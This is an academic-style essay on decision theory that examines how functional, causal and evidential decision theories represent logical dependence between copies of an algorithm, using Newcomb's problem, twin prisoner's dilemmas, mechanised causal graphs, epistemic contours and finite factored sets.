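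Yudkowsky's argument that Andy controls the output relies on a distinction between changing something and determining it. Andy can't change the output, because he would have to make it different from what it was before, and the output of a computation has no earlier value. But his deliberation determines the output, because the computation reaches its result through his weighing of the options. On this view, he controls the output in the only sense in which anyone controls a decision.

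A critic can point out that a calculator determines the product it displays in much the same way, and few people would say that a calculator on Mars controls the display on Venus. Yudkowsky could answer that a calculator doesn't compare the consequences of possible answers before giving one. Andy does, and he answers as he does because of that comparison. This difference explains why it makes sense to advise Andy and not the calculator. It is less clear that the difference gives Andy any influence over a simulation that finished running yesterday, and a causal theorist will say that it gives him none.

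Yudkowsky also discusses a version of Newcomb's problem from the science writer Martin Gardner, in which the agent receives the million if a number the predictor has already written down is prime. The predictor writes a prime only if it expects the agent to take one box. Suppose the number is 91, which is 7 × 13. It seems absurd that Andy could make 91 prime by leaving a box behind, and TDT does not have to claim that he could. If his computation had a different output, the predictor would have written a different number, such as 97, and 91 would still be composite. Andy therefore has to hold the factors of 91 fixed while he varies the output of his own program, even though both are mathematical facts.

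## Which arrows should enter and leave the node for a decision procedure?

Andy can vary the output of his program while holding the factors of 91 fixed only if the graph has no arrow from the output to the factors. Hardly anyone would draw that arrow, but others are harder to judge. Whenever analysts leave one out, they claim that something would have stayed the same if the computation had given a different result.

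### Three things an agent could set

Anna Salamon (2009), in *Decision theory*, compares agents that apply the do-operator to their physical act, their physical makeup (the circuitry that turns inputs into the act) or the output of their algorithm. Setting a variable this way deletes the arrows into it, so an agent must treat the variable it sets as independent, given what the agent already knows, of everything that variable does not affect.

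Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem scans the agent's brain, so the graph has an arrow from the agent's makeup to the prediction. An agent that sets its makeup therefore takes one box, while an agent that sets its act has to hold the prediction fixed and so takes both.

In a prisoner's dilemma against a twin, an agent that sets its makeup chooses differently from one that sets its algorithm's output. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, an agent and a twin who reasons the same way each choose, in separate rooms, whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. The agent's makeup has no physical effect on the twin, so an agent that sets its makeup holds the twin's choice fixed and defects for the extra $1,000. An agent that sets the output of their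 shared algorithm expects both choices to change together, so it cooperates.

| What the agent sets | What it must treat as independent | Predictor with a brain scanner | Twin in another room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its act | Everything the act does not affect, including the prediction | Both boxes | Defect |
| Its makeup | Everything the makeup does not physically affect, including the twin's makeup | One box | Defect |
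| Its algorithm's output | Everything that is not downstream of the output in the graph | One box | Cooperate |

An agent that sets its makeup also has to choose when the change happens, since a change after the scan would not affect the prediction. But once it has chosen a time, physics determines what the makeup affects. We have no comparable way to find out what is downstream of an algorithm's output.

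### FDT takes the graph as given

Functional decision theory (FDT) recommends the act a with the highest value of

E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

V is the payoff, P the agent's probabilities, G the graph and x whatever the agent has observed. FDT(P, G, x) is a node for the output of the agent's decision function given the inputs P, G and x. The agent can include this node without knowing its value, as the bettor did with the product of 678 and 987. Replacing the node with the physical act gives CDT's rule, except that CDT conditions on x.

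Yudkowsky and Soares first consider a more ambitious rule, which would use an operator that works out what the world would be like if any given logical sentence were true. One could use it to find, for example, how probable the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false. They say it is unclear how to define such an operator, so they instead require someone to supply a graph that already shows how changing a logical variable affects everything else.

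They acknowledge that this puts FDT on weaker foundations than CDT. Pearl explained how to work out causal structure from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for logical dependence, and it may not be possible within Pearl's framework. They call this "perhaps the largest open problem in the study of functional decision theory". Topper's *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) also reports that there is no method for detecting such dependencies from raw data.

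The gap matters because FDT's recommendation can depend on which arrows the graph includes. Topper points out that FDT agrees with CDT whenever the agent's act is the only variable that depends on the decision function. So if the graph for Newcomb's problem has no arrow from the function's output to the prediction, FDT recommends taking both boxes instead of one.

### Copies, near-copies and opposites

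Altair describes how TDT could add arrows to a large graph. TDT would find every variable that results from a computation, group those that result from the same computation, and give each group a logical node as a parent. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, explain the assumption behind such arrows: several implementations of the same function would have the same result even in a counterfactual case, for logical rather than causal reasons.

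Even exact copies of an agent's algorithm can be hard to recognise. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, ask how an agent would recognise its own algorithm in a program that was written in a different language or deliberately disguised. No general procedure can determine whether two arbitrary programs always give the same output, so an agent could recognise many copies but could not be sure of finding them all.

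Agents may also be unsure whether their opponent is a copy of them. Suppose a prisoner's dilemma pays each player 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Altair gives the opponent's choice two logical parents: the output of TDT, and the output of whatever other procedure the opponent might use. If the opponent uses TDT with probability t, cooperating is worth 2t − 1 more than defecting, so a TDT agent should cooperate if t is greater than one half.

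This calculation assumes there is no arrow between the two logical nodes. If the other procedure tends to reach the same conclusions as TDT because both respond to the same considerations, the agent might have reason to cooperate at a lower value of t.

Finding every copy would still not be enough. Soares and Fallenstein describe an opponent who does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise, depending on a random variable X. They think the graph should be:

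agent's act ← agent's output → opponent's act ← X

The opponent is not running the agent's algorithm, but the opponent's act depends on its output. With the payoffs above, setting the output gives:

| Chance that the opponent mirrors the agent | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 1 |
| 80% | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 75% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 |
| 0% | 0 | 3 |

At 50%, the opponent still responds to the agent, but mirroring and reversing cancel on average, as with the bell that rings when two coins match. The two acts are therefore uncorrelated, and someone who looked only at records of past games might leave out the arrow from the output to the opponent's act. An agent who learns X before choosing should cooperate if the opponent will mirror and defect if the opponent will reverse. Without the arrow, the agent would defect in both cases and get 1 instead of 2 from an opponent who mirrors.

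Leaving out the arrow between X and the agent's output is also a substantive assumption. If the opponent mirrored defectors and reversed cooperators, X would depend on the output, and the opponent would defect every time.

### What should point into the node?

Setting a logical node deletes the arrows into it, so they do not affect the calculation of what happens when an agent sets the node. Salamon leaves them out of the diagrams for this reason. But the arrows do affect what we can infer about the node and what we should expect if someone alters the agent.

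In Yudkowsky's graph for Andy and his simulation, Andy's initial state is the parent of the output, and the output is the parent of both choices. Suppose a surgeon changes Andy's brain after someone has copied it. In the graph, the change passes through the shared output and alters the simulation's choice too, even though the simulation is still running the old program.

We can avoid this mistake by giving each program's output a separate node. Andy's brain then determines which program he runs, and so which of these nodes his choice follows. Altair has a similar graph for calculators:

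state of the machine → display ← product

The machine's state and the product are marginally independent in this graph. This seems right, since rewiring a calculator does not change 678 × 987. The display is a collider, so learning what it shows can make the machine's state and the product dependent. If it shows 669168 and we work out that the product must end in 6, we can infer that the machine is faulty.

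A participant in the discussion of Salamon's post suggests another way to put the algorithm and the makeup in one graph:

abstract algorithm → makeup → act

In this graph, the makeup screens off the act from the algorithm, so someone who had examined two machines completely would have to treat their outputs as independent. The graph that traced both calculators' displays to a shared factory has the same defect.

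The arrow from algorithm to makeup also allows too much to change when the agent sets the output. In the smoking problem that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, a lesion makes people love smoking and raises their chance of lung cancer from 1% to 99%. Smoking is worth $1,000, and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. They want FDT to recommend smoking, because the agent's decision does not affect the lesion. But if the lesion is part of the makeup, setting the output to "smoke" could make the lesion more likely, and an increase of just over 0.1 percentage points would reverse the recommendation. To avoid this, an analyst would have to separate the parts of the brain that carry out the decision procedure from those that merely accompany it.

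Participants in the same discussion also ask how the graph should represent hardware errors. One points out that Pearl's graphs already give each variable an error term, so an independent fault that occasionally makes Andy act against his program needs no new node. But if a cosmic ray may have changed Andy's program after the predictor copied it, Andy doesn't know which logical node his choice follows. Another participant suggests setting each possible node in turn and averaging the results, weighted by the probability that his choice follows that node.

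This works well for Andy in Newcomb's problem. Taking one box is worth $979,000 more if he is still running the original program. If the ray has changed it, the prediction does not depend on his current output, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more. So he should take both only if he is at least about 99.9% sure that his program has changed.

### Can one logical fact affect another?

Suppose one calculator computes 678 × 987 and another computes only the last digit of 8 × 7. The bettor thinks the first will show 669186 or 669168, and the second 6 or 8, with each possibility equally likely. At first, the bettor does not notice that the second calculator gives the last digit of the first one's answer.

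| What the bettor has worked out | Chance of 669186 | Chance of 6 | Chance of both | Independent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 50% | 25% | Yes |
| How the two answers are related | 50% | 50% | 50% | No |
| Both answers | 100% | 100% | 100% | Yes |

The answers in the first row are independent only because the bettor has not yet noticed the connection between them, as with 678 × 987 and 339 × 1974. The answers in the last row are trivially independent because both are certain.

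In between, the nodes need some connection, but it is hard to say which way the arrow should point. We could draw it from the product to its last digit, since the product determines the digit, but then setting the digit to 8 would leave the product at 669186, which does not end in 8. If we instead drew it from the digit to the product, since the bettor can use the digit to work out the product, setting the digit to 8 would change the product to 669168, which is just as impossible.

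This is the difficulty we had with total cholesterol and its components, and it has a similar solution. We can use one node for the product, with an arrow to each display, and the second display will show only the last digit. But this works only after we notice how the calculations are related.

Two programs that agree on most inputs are harder to represent. Suppose they agree on 99 out of 100 inputs, and each can output only "cooperate" or "defect". If we don't know which input is the exception, one program's output is strong evidence that the other's is the same. If we know they are receiving the exceptional input, we can still infer one output from the other, because the two must be opposite. FDT's node stands for the output on a particular input, so agreement on other inputs matters only if it is evidence about the outputs on this one.

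Two outputs can agree perfectly even when neither depends on the other. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists* describes programs that play a prisoner's dilemma after reading each other's code. CooperateBot always cooperates, while FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. An agent that cooperates with both gets 2 each time, so the records of the two games look the same. Yet defecting would get the agent 3 against CooperateBot and only 1 against FairBot. The graph should therefore have an arrow from the agent's output to the opponent's choice when the opponent is FairBot, but not when it is CooperateBot. We can tell the two cases apart by reading the opponents' code, but not by counting how often they agree with the agent.

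When two FairBots face each other, each one's choice depends on what it can prove about the other, so we seem to need arrows in both directions, which would make a cycle. Spohn could avoid a similar cycle between income and social status by giving each variable a date, but mathematical facts have no dates. Arbital explains that Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that both programs find the proof they need and cooperate. So we can calculate what they will do without deciding which output is the parent of the other.

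Arbital questions whether the rules for causal graphs can usefully represent logical correlations more complicated than one algorithm running in two places. The examples of the last digit and the two FairBots support this doubt, because the relationship in each is clear but any arrow we draw misrepresents it.

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, solves a different part of the problem. It assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and revises them as it computes more. The probabilities behave like prices in a market where no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The method gives a principled way to be uncertain about a product that nobody has calculated yet.

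The method also assigns probabilities to combinations of claims, so the bettor could use it to find how strongly two calculations are correlated. But probabilities alone did not determine the arrows in the pavement example, and here we have no intervention to help us choose between graphs. We could order logical facts by when a reasoner proves them, but different people might work out the product and its last digit in different orders.

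Some functional decision theorists hope to avoid drawing any arrows by conditioning on the output instead of setting it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that we lack a definition of conditional probability that works for false logical sentences. Logical induction does not remove this obstacle, because as the reasoner becomes certain that a program will not give some output, the probability of that output approaches zero and conditioning on it becomes less informative.

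### MacAskill's objections

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, first objects that FDT sometimes recommends an option certain to be worse than another. This happens in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. If the agent sees that they are full, CDT and EDT take that as given and recommend taking both boxes.

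After seeing two full boxes, an FDT agent sets a different node, the output of its decision function for that observation. This node has an arrow to the prediction, so the agent treats the contents of the second box as depending on the output, even while looking at the money, and leaves the $1,000 behind. Yudkowsky and Soares defend this by pointing out that agents who would take both boxes almost always find the second one empty. That is a good reason to want to be an agent who leaves the $1,000, but it is less persuasive as advice to someone who can already see the million. A critic can accept every arrow in the graph and still reject the advice.

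MacAskill also argues that FDT fails to recommend taking one box in most versions of Newcomb's problem, although FDT was motivated largely by the aim of getting this case right. The arrow from the output to the prediction belongs in the graph only if the predictor in some way models the agent's reasoning, and a predictor could be very accurate without doing so.

A participant in the discussion of Salamon's post describes a predictor that looks only at the color of the dot on a person's forehead. Everyone with a red dot has a mental dysfunction that makes them take one box. Everyone with a blue dot has a working brain, and they have all taken both. The participant thinks TDT, FDT's predecessor, should recommend taking both boxes here, because the prediction does not depend on the agent's reasoning.

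Salamon replies that it depends on how the predictor came to rely on dots. If the predictor calculated what people like the agent would do and based the rule on the answer, the agent's output might have an arrow to the rule. In that case, if people like the agent took one box, a blue dot would have led the predictor to fill the box. If the rule had some other origin, it would stay the same whatever they did. This is a reasonable reply, but it means an agent cannot apply the theory without knowing the history of the predictor's method. Nozick's story gives only the predictor's record of success.

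A third objection is that an arbitrarily small change to the world can change FDT's recommendation. In a series of predictors, each could be slightly less like a simulation of the agent than the one before. If the arrow is present for the first and absent for the last, it seems a tiny difference must remove it somewhere in between.

One reply is that the same can happen to CDT, since a small physical change can determine whether an act causes something. Another is that dependence comes in degrees. Suppose the predictor simulates the agent with probability s, with 99% accuracy, and otherwise uses a method unrelated to the agent's output. The expected value of taking one box then exceeds that of taking both by $980,000 × s − $1,000. This advantage shrinks smoothly as s falls, and the recommendation switches to taking both boxes at about s = 0.1%, where the two options have nearly equal value.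 However, this calculation covers only a random choice between two clear methods, and doesn't show how to measure dependence on the agent's output when a single method partly resembles the agent's reasoning.

MacAskill's most fundamental objection is that there may be no fact about which algorithm a physical process implements. Suppose a foreign calculator is identical to ours, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If a minus sign means "positive" in that country, both calculators give the same answers, but if it means what it means here, the foreign one is computing something else. The foreign calculator is physically the same under either interpretation, so it seems strange that a rational choice could depend on which interpretation we adopt.

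We don't have to decide this to draw the graph. We can give both displays the same logical parent L and specify that the ordinary calculator shows L while the foreign one shows −L. Anyone who knows how both machines work can then use either display to predict the other. The opponent who reversed the agent's choices needed the same treatment, and we didn't have to say whether that opponent was running the agent's algorithm.

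But once we allow translations between outputs, we need to limit them. Suppose another machine adds 678 and 987 and shows 1,665. If we add 667,521 to its display, we get the product of the two numbers, 669,186. With a suitable translation, we could match any two machines this way and draw arrows everywhere.

We can exclude this code because nobody could write it down without first working out both answers, but someone who has done no arithmetic can state the rule about minus signs. Whether a rule can be stated without working out the answers seems to be a good test for when one display is evidence about another. It is a less satisfactory test for what an agent controls, because it depends on what an observer happens to know. The objection therefore matters little when logical nodes are used for prediction, but it is still a serious problem for FDT.

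### What follows from an impossible output?

Schwarz criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares's paper in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). One of his criticisms, quoted in *Contaminated Worlds Theory*, is that anything follows from a mathematically false supposition. Andy makes such a supposition whenever he considers an output that his program will not give. In ordinary logic, he could then derive both that the opaque box is full and that it is empty.

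Soares and Fallenstein had already described how this could make an actual procedure go wrong. The procedure evaluates a program's options by searching for proofs of the form "if the program chooses X, the payoff will be Y", and recommends the option with the highest provable payoff. Suppose the options High, Medium and Low have payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, and the program always chooses Low.

1. The procedure can prove that the program does not choose Medium.
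2. A false statement implies everything, so it can also prove that if the program chooses Medium, the payoff is 3.
3. The procedure may therefore recommend Medium, although High is better.

The problem disappears when the procedure evaluates its own choice. If it could prove that it would not choose Medium, it could also prove that choosing Medium leads to the best payoff, and might then choose Medium, which would contradict the first proof. As long as arithmetic is consistent, no such proof exists. But Soares and Fallenstein do not think this trick explains what it means to say that a program "would" have chosen something else.

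A graph avoids the problem because, as we saw with TDT, Andy can set the output without working out all its logical consequences. But whoever supplies the graph must then decide which mathematical facts would have stayed the same, so answering Schwarz's objection requires the missing account of how to draw the graph.

Yudkowsky and Soares find that Andy cannot avoid impossible suppositions by asking what would happen if he used a different decision function. He can suppose that without contradiction, but the predictor modelled the function he actually uses. To keep the prediction matching his choice, he has to suppose that his actual function would have behaved like the new one, which is the impossible supposition he was trying to avoid.

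They accept that FDT's main drawback compared with CDT is that it lacks an account of such reasoning, but they regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproven conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably contradictory. An FDT agent also needs to answer only a narrow range of questions, such as how a predictor would have responded to a different output.

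The comparison with mathematicians is too loose to settle the matter. A mathematician who supposes that a conjecture is false follows the consequences as far as possible and welcomes a contradiction, because it proves the conjecture. Andy needs to stop before he reaches a contradiction, and he needs a reason for stopping at a particular point. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* also treats the lack of a theory of impossible suppositions as a challenge for FDT, and notes that FDT's defenders admit they have no full account.

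*Contaminated Worlds Theory* explores whether we could test an imagined world for contradictions, much as mathematicians try to prove that a formal system is consistent. FDT may deal with a narrow enough range of questions for this to work. But FDT has no axioms on which to run such a test, and failing to find a proof of consistency would not show that a world was inconsistent. The essay calls the idea speculative.

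### Comparing the processes directly

A participant in the discussion of Salamon's post questions whether we need the abstract node at all. When two plants look alike, we compare them and find that they match, without calling them instances of an ideal plant. The participant suggests that we could likewise compare the physical processes in two heads directly, without relating each of them to a mathematical object that has no location. Treating the processes as instances of one abstract function also hides how we would establish that they match, which we may be unable to do.

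Yudkowsky and Soares could accept most of this. They say they introduce a logical object only to simplify the exposition and that they take no position on what such objects are. They could instead say that the two decision makers depend on each other.

Still, a logical node makes the graph much simpler. Connecting every pair of ten calculators working on the same product takes 45 direct links, while a logical node needs only ten arrows. Direct links could also leave out information because, as with the two coins and the bell, we can know how each pair is related without knowing how the whole group is related. And if only a direct link connects Andy's choice to the simulation's, we still need a rule for whether to keep that link when Andy sets his choice.

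## Can the dependence be drawn without a logical node?

We might not need a logical node if we could represent the dependence between two copies in some other way. To compare the alternatives, we will use a single case. An agent plays the prisoner's dilemma once against an exact copy, which runs the same program on the same inputs in a separate room. Neither player can affect the other, and the agent's payoffs are the ones we used earlier:

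| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

Suppose the agent has not yet worked out what the program will do and considers both choices equally likely. If the agent holds the copy's choice fixed, the expected payoff is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1 for cooperating and 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2 for defecting. If the agent instead expects the copy's choice to change along with its own, the payoff is 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting.

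### Giving each variable a rule

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* pairs each variable in an ordinary causal graph with a second variable, called its mechanism. The mechanism sets the probabilities of the first variable's values given its other parents. For a choice, the mechanism is the agent's decision rule, such as "cooperate" or "take one box if both are full". Mechanisms can also affect one another. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's decision rule affects both the choice and the predictor's forecasting rule, so the graph does not need a separate variable for the agent's disposition.

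Let D be the choice, R the decision rule, O whatever the agent has observed and U the payoff. The three main decision theories then choose the option with the highest value of:

- EDT: E[U | D = d, O = o]
- CDT: E[U | do(D = d), O = o]
- FDT: E[U | do(R = r)]

FDT's formula leaves out O, which matters when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. Agents who would take both boxes on seeing them full receive only $11,000 on average. Agents who would leave the $1,000 behind if they saw the million, but take it otherwise, receive $990,010. A theory is called updateless if it chooses a rule without conditioning on what the agent has observed. EDT and CDT also have updateless versions, and FDT has a version that does condition on observations:

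| Theory | Both boxes transparent and full | Against a copy |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Defect |
| FDT, conditioning on observations | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | Cooperate |

Updateless CDT behaves like the agent we saw earlier that sets its own physical makeup. Its rule physically affects the predictor's forecast but not the copy's rule, because the two rules only share a source code:

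agent's rule ← source code → copy's rule

Setting the agent's rule deletes the arrow into it from the source code. The copy's chance of cooperating stays at 50%, so the expected payoffs are 1 for cooperating and 2 for defecting. FDT needs a different graph:

source code → agent's rule → copy's rule

Intervening on the agent's rule in this graph means changing what the source code compiles to wherever it runs. The arrow to the copy's rule remains after the intervention, so cooperating yields a payoff of 2 and defecting yields 1. The paper calls this a logical-causal model and describes the agent's rule as an abstract logical variable. The model therefore still contains a logical node, now as one of the mechanisms.

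Mechanised graphs obey the ordinary Markov condition. An agent who has read the source code knows the common cause of the two rules, so the first graph wrongly implies that the rules are independent. This is the mistake we saw with two working calculators. If the agent accepted that independence, even EDT would recommend defecting.

The second graph avoids this mistake, but the direction of its arrow depends on who is drawing it. The paper notes that we could imagine the two rules causing each other, but it models the situation from one agent's point of view. The copy could use the same reasoning to draw the arrow the other way.

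We could test the first, physical graph by finding similar agents and assigning them rules at random. If we gave one of two copies a new rule, the other would keep its old one, as that graph predicts. No such experiment could test the second graph, which is why, according to the paper, FDT still needs a theory of logical causality.

The paper suggests that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute, since it needs only correlations, which we can estimate from records. Updateless EDT appears to differ from FDT only in cases such as the smoking lesion, which some philosophers consider poorly defined. Anyone who thinks that case is clear enough, and that the agent should smoke, has a reason to reject the substitute.

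Mechanised graphs more clearly succeed at making some decision problems consistent. Suppose an agent facing transparent boxes follows the rule "take one box only if the second is empty". A predictor who fills the second box only if they forecast that the agent will take one box will always be wrong. The graph would also have a cycle, since the prediction affects the choice and the choice determines the prediction. If the predictor instead forecasts what the agent would do on seeing a full box, the prediction depends only on the agent's rule, and the cycle disappears.

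### Links that an intervention does not cut

*Concrete Causation* (Poellinger 2012) adds a new kind of undirected link, called an epistemic contour, to an ordinary causal graph. It joins two variables when the value of either determines the value of the other. One example joins "lightning" in a simple graph of a thunderstorm to "atmospheric electrostatic discharge" in a scientific one. Someone can then explain thunder by the collision of particles in a cloud, although neither graph alone contained both.

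An intervention on a linked variable deletes the arrows into that variable and into every variable linked to it, but leaves the links in place. In Newcomb's problem, Poellinger links the choice to the prediction:

decision → choice — prediction → contents of the box

If the agent sets the choice, the arrow from the decision disappears, but the prediction still changes to match the choice, so the agent should take one box. Spohn's reflexive graphs lead to the same recommendation by making an earlier decision a common cause of the choice and the prediction. Poellinger (2013), in *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, argues that a link between the choice and the prediction is more intuitive than this common cause and closer to Nozick's story.

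Poellinger says that the choice determines the prediction without causing it. The link carries information backwards in time, which Poellinger concedes would fail as an account of physical events. The link instead represents how people organise what they know, including knowledge that isn't causal.

Poellinger treats the prisoner's dilemma the same way, with a link that represents each prisoner's belief that the two think alike. If we link the choices of our agent and its copy, setting the agent's choice also sets the copy's, so the agent gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting.

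The ordinary Markov condition no longer works, because a linked variable can get its value either from its parents or across the link. Poellinger replaces it with a modified version of d-separation, which treats linked variables as a single node. The graph must have no cycles after we merge them. Suppose we include the hardware that each player runs on:

agent's hardware → agent's choice — copy's choice ← copy's hardware

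Merging the choices gives a collider, so the two pieces of hardware are independent until we learn what the players chose.

But the two arrows can give the merged node conflicting values. Suppose the program cooperates when it runs properly, but a cosmic ray has damaged the copy's hardware, so the copy defects. The agent's hardware still works, so the arrow on that side gives "cooperate", while the link requires the two choices to match.

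Poellinger resolves such conflicts by labelling some values as defaults and others as deviations. If only one side deviates from its default, that side determines both variables, and we ignore the arrows into the other. In our case, a cosmic ray that hit the copy's computer would make the agent in another room defect. If both sides deviate and give conflicting values, we cannot use the graph for inference.

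This treatment suits lightning and electrical discharge, because nobody could produce one without the other. The two players are different, since someone could bribe the agent to defect while the copy kept cooperating. The agent would then get 3, but the link makes this outcome impossible.

Poellinger could reply that exact copies always match by definition, so the damaged copy and the bribed agent are outside the example. That would preserve the recommendation to cooperate, but the graph could no longer represent what happens when someone interferes with one player. We could fix this by linking the outputs of the two computations instead of the players' physical choices, and letting each piece of hardware fail separately. But a logical node represents the very value that those two outputs share.

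### Adding correlations to causal decision theory

A 2014 proposal on an online forum keeps CDT but adds links between agents whose decisions are correlated. Its defenders think CDT fails in Newcomb's problem because CDT's graph can't represent a correlation that isn't causal. With the added links, an agent could trace the consequences of an act along both links and arrows. An agent playing against an exact copy of itself would then expect matching choices and cooperate.

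The links could also represent relationships other than an exact match. For example, if an opponent always does the opposite of the agent, the link would reverse the agent's choice. People have suggested learning these relationships from data by regression.

We can't add a link for every correlation, because that would turn CDT into EDT. An agent would refuse to smoke merely because smoking is correlated with a gene. One version of the proposal avoids this by linking two agents only if they would act alike on the decisions in question, whatever their beliefs. Exact copies meet this condition, but a smoker and a gene do not, because a gene doesn't make decisions.

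We also need a rule to replace the Markov condition, so that we know what we may infer when a link is missing. Two existing kinds of link support different inferences. Suppose we know that a fault in the agent's hardware may have affected its choice. If the link is a double-headed arc, which stands for an unrecorded common cause, the fault is not evidence about the copy's choice. If the link is undirected and represents a feedback process, the fault is evidence about the copy's choice, because the two players have been adjusting to each other.

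The arc gives the right answer for copies who can't affect each other. But intervening on the agent's choice deletes the arc, so the agent would expect 1 from cooperating and 2 from defecting. A feedback link would carry the effect of an intervention to the copy, but also the effect of a hardware fault or a bribe.

The proposal therefore needs a link that transmits the agent's choice when the agent deliberates, but not when something interferes with the agent's body. A logical node makes this distinction easily, because deliberation changes the output that both players share, while a fault changes only one player's physical choice. A theory without the node needs another way to tell the two cases apart.

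Learning the links from data would not solve this problem. Suppose several copies of a learning program each control one robot arm, and the arms always move together. Each copy would observe the same thing whether it controlled all the arms or only one. Regression can show how closely the movements match, but not which arms each copy controls.

### Starting with possibilities

In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant (2021) uses no arrows or links. He argues that Pearl's method relies heavily on someone having already divided the world into variables. He instead starts with a set of possibilities and treats any way of sorting them into groups as a variable.

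Our dilemma has four possibilities, one for each cell of the payoff table. We can sort them by what the agent chooses, by what the copy chooses, or by whether the two choices match. Any two of these variables determine the third, which is a problem in a causal graph.

A factorisation is a set of variables, called factors, such that every combination of their values picks out exactly one possibility. The agent's choice and the copy's choice form a factorisation. So do the agent's choice and whether the choices match. For instance, if the agent defects and the choices match, the only possibility is that both defect. All three variables together do not form a factorisation, because no possibility has the agent and the copy both cooperating and their choices not matching.

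Garrabrant then defines three relations:

- The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors from which we can always work out its value.
- Two variables are orthogonal if their histories have no factor in common.
- One variable is before another if the second variable's history contains every factor in the first's.

The factors must be independent of one another in any probability distribution we use. Garrabrant proves that two variables are orthogonal exactly when they are independent in every such distribution, and proves a similar result for conditional independence. This theorem replaces the Markov condition and d-separation.

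The definitions also allow one variable to determine another. For example, a product determines its last digit, so the product's history contains the digit's history. We don't have to decide which way to draw an arrow between them. We also don't have to consider a product of 669186 with a last digit of 8, because that combination is not one of the possibilities.

*Factored space models* (Garrabrant, 2024) gives a more general reason for using something other than a graph. When some variables determine others, there is usually no causal graph that satisfies both the Markov condition and faithfulness. For example, the program's output and the choices of two copies that never malfunction are all correlated, but each of these three variables screens off the other two from each other. Any graph without cycles that implies all three conditional independences also implies that the variables are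 marginally independent, which contradicts their correlation.

To work out what would happen if a factor had a different value, we change it and keep the other factors fixed. Suppose both players are cooperating. The agent's payoff from defecting instead depends on the factors:

| Factors | What changes | Agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's choice, copy's choice | Agent's choice | 3 |
| Agent's choice, whether they match | Agent's choice | 1 |
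| Copy's choice, whether they match | Copy's choice | 1 |
| Copy's choice, whether they match | Whether they match | 3 |

Suppose the players have matched in every past game and cooperated in half of them. These records rule out the first pair of factors, which would make the players' choices independent, but they fit the other two pairs equally well. The second pair puts the agent's choice before the copy's, and the third puts the copy's before the agent's. We therefore can't determine the order from the records, which is the same problem we had with the arrow between the two players' rules.

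We could remove the possibilities in which the choices differ, since exact copies never reach them, leaving only mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The agent's choice and the copy's choice are then the same variable, and changing it from cooperation to defection lowers the agent's payoff from 2 to 1. But this assumes that the agent should ignore the possibility of defecting while the copy cooperates, which the causal theorist denies.

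Alternatively, we could include more possibilities. Let the factors be the program's output, a possible fault in the agent's hardware and a possible fault in the copy's. Each fault reverses that player's choice. If both players are cooperating without faults, there are two ways to make the agent defect:

- Change the program's output. Both players defect, and the agent gets 1.
- Add a fault to the agent's hardware. Only the agent defects, and it gets 3.

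Garrabrant calls a variable counterfactable if its value fixes every factor in its history. The agent's choice is not counterfactable here, because either the program's output or a fault could cause the agent to defect. A weaker condition allows this ambiguity if it makes no difference to anything we care about. The agent's choice fails that condition too, since the payoff is 1 in one case and 3 in the other.

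Garrabrant suggests that this explains why some counterfactuals seem clear and others don't. In our case, it shows exactly where CDT and FDT disagree. The causal theorist holds the program's output fixed when comparing acts, and the functional theorist changes it. The method does not determine which of them is right, and the factor they disagree about is again a logical node.

Garrabrant also uses factors to define when an agent observes something, though he calls these applications speculative. An agent observes an event only if its choice is orthogonal to whether the event occurs. When the event does not occur, the choice must also be orthogonal to everything the agent cares about. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the first condition fails because the contents depend on what the agent would choose. An agent looking at the million therefore doesn't observe it in Garrabrant's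 sense. This gives a proponent of FDT a reason not to condition on the contents, but a causal theorist who picked factors that made the agent's choice orthogonal to the contents would reach the opposite conclusion.

Finite factored sets remove the difficulty of drawing arrows between variables that determine each other. The disagreement about the copies then becomes a disagreement about which possibilities and factors to use, and which factor the agent changes.

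### What the story of the copies does not tell us

The causal and functional theorists agree that the players run the same program, always match and cannot affect each other. Each can use any of the four methods to support their own recommendation by adding a further assumption:

| Method | Assumption that leads to defecting | Assumption that leads to cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanised graphs | The source code is a common cause of both rules. | The agent's rule affects the copy's rule. |
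| Epistemic contours | The two choices can come apart, so no link joins them. | The two choices cannot come apart, so a link joins them. |
| CDT with correlation links | The correlation ends when the agent intervenes. | The correlation continues when the agent chooses. |
| Finite factored sets | The agent changes a factor that affects only itself. | The agent changes a factor that affects both players. |

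Some of the methods need other information too. Poellinger's links need default values to resolve conflicts, and a program that is equally likely to cooperate or defect may have no obvious default. Garrabrant's method needs a list of possibilities. He also leaves open whether any procedure can always use a list of independences to determine which variables come before others.

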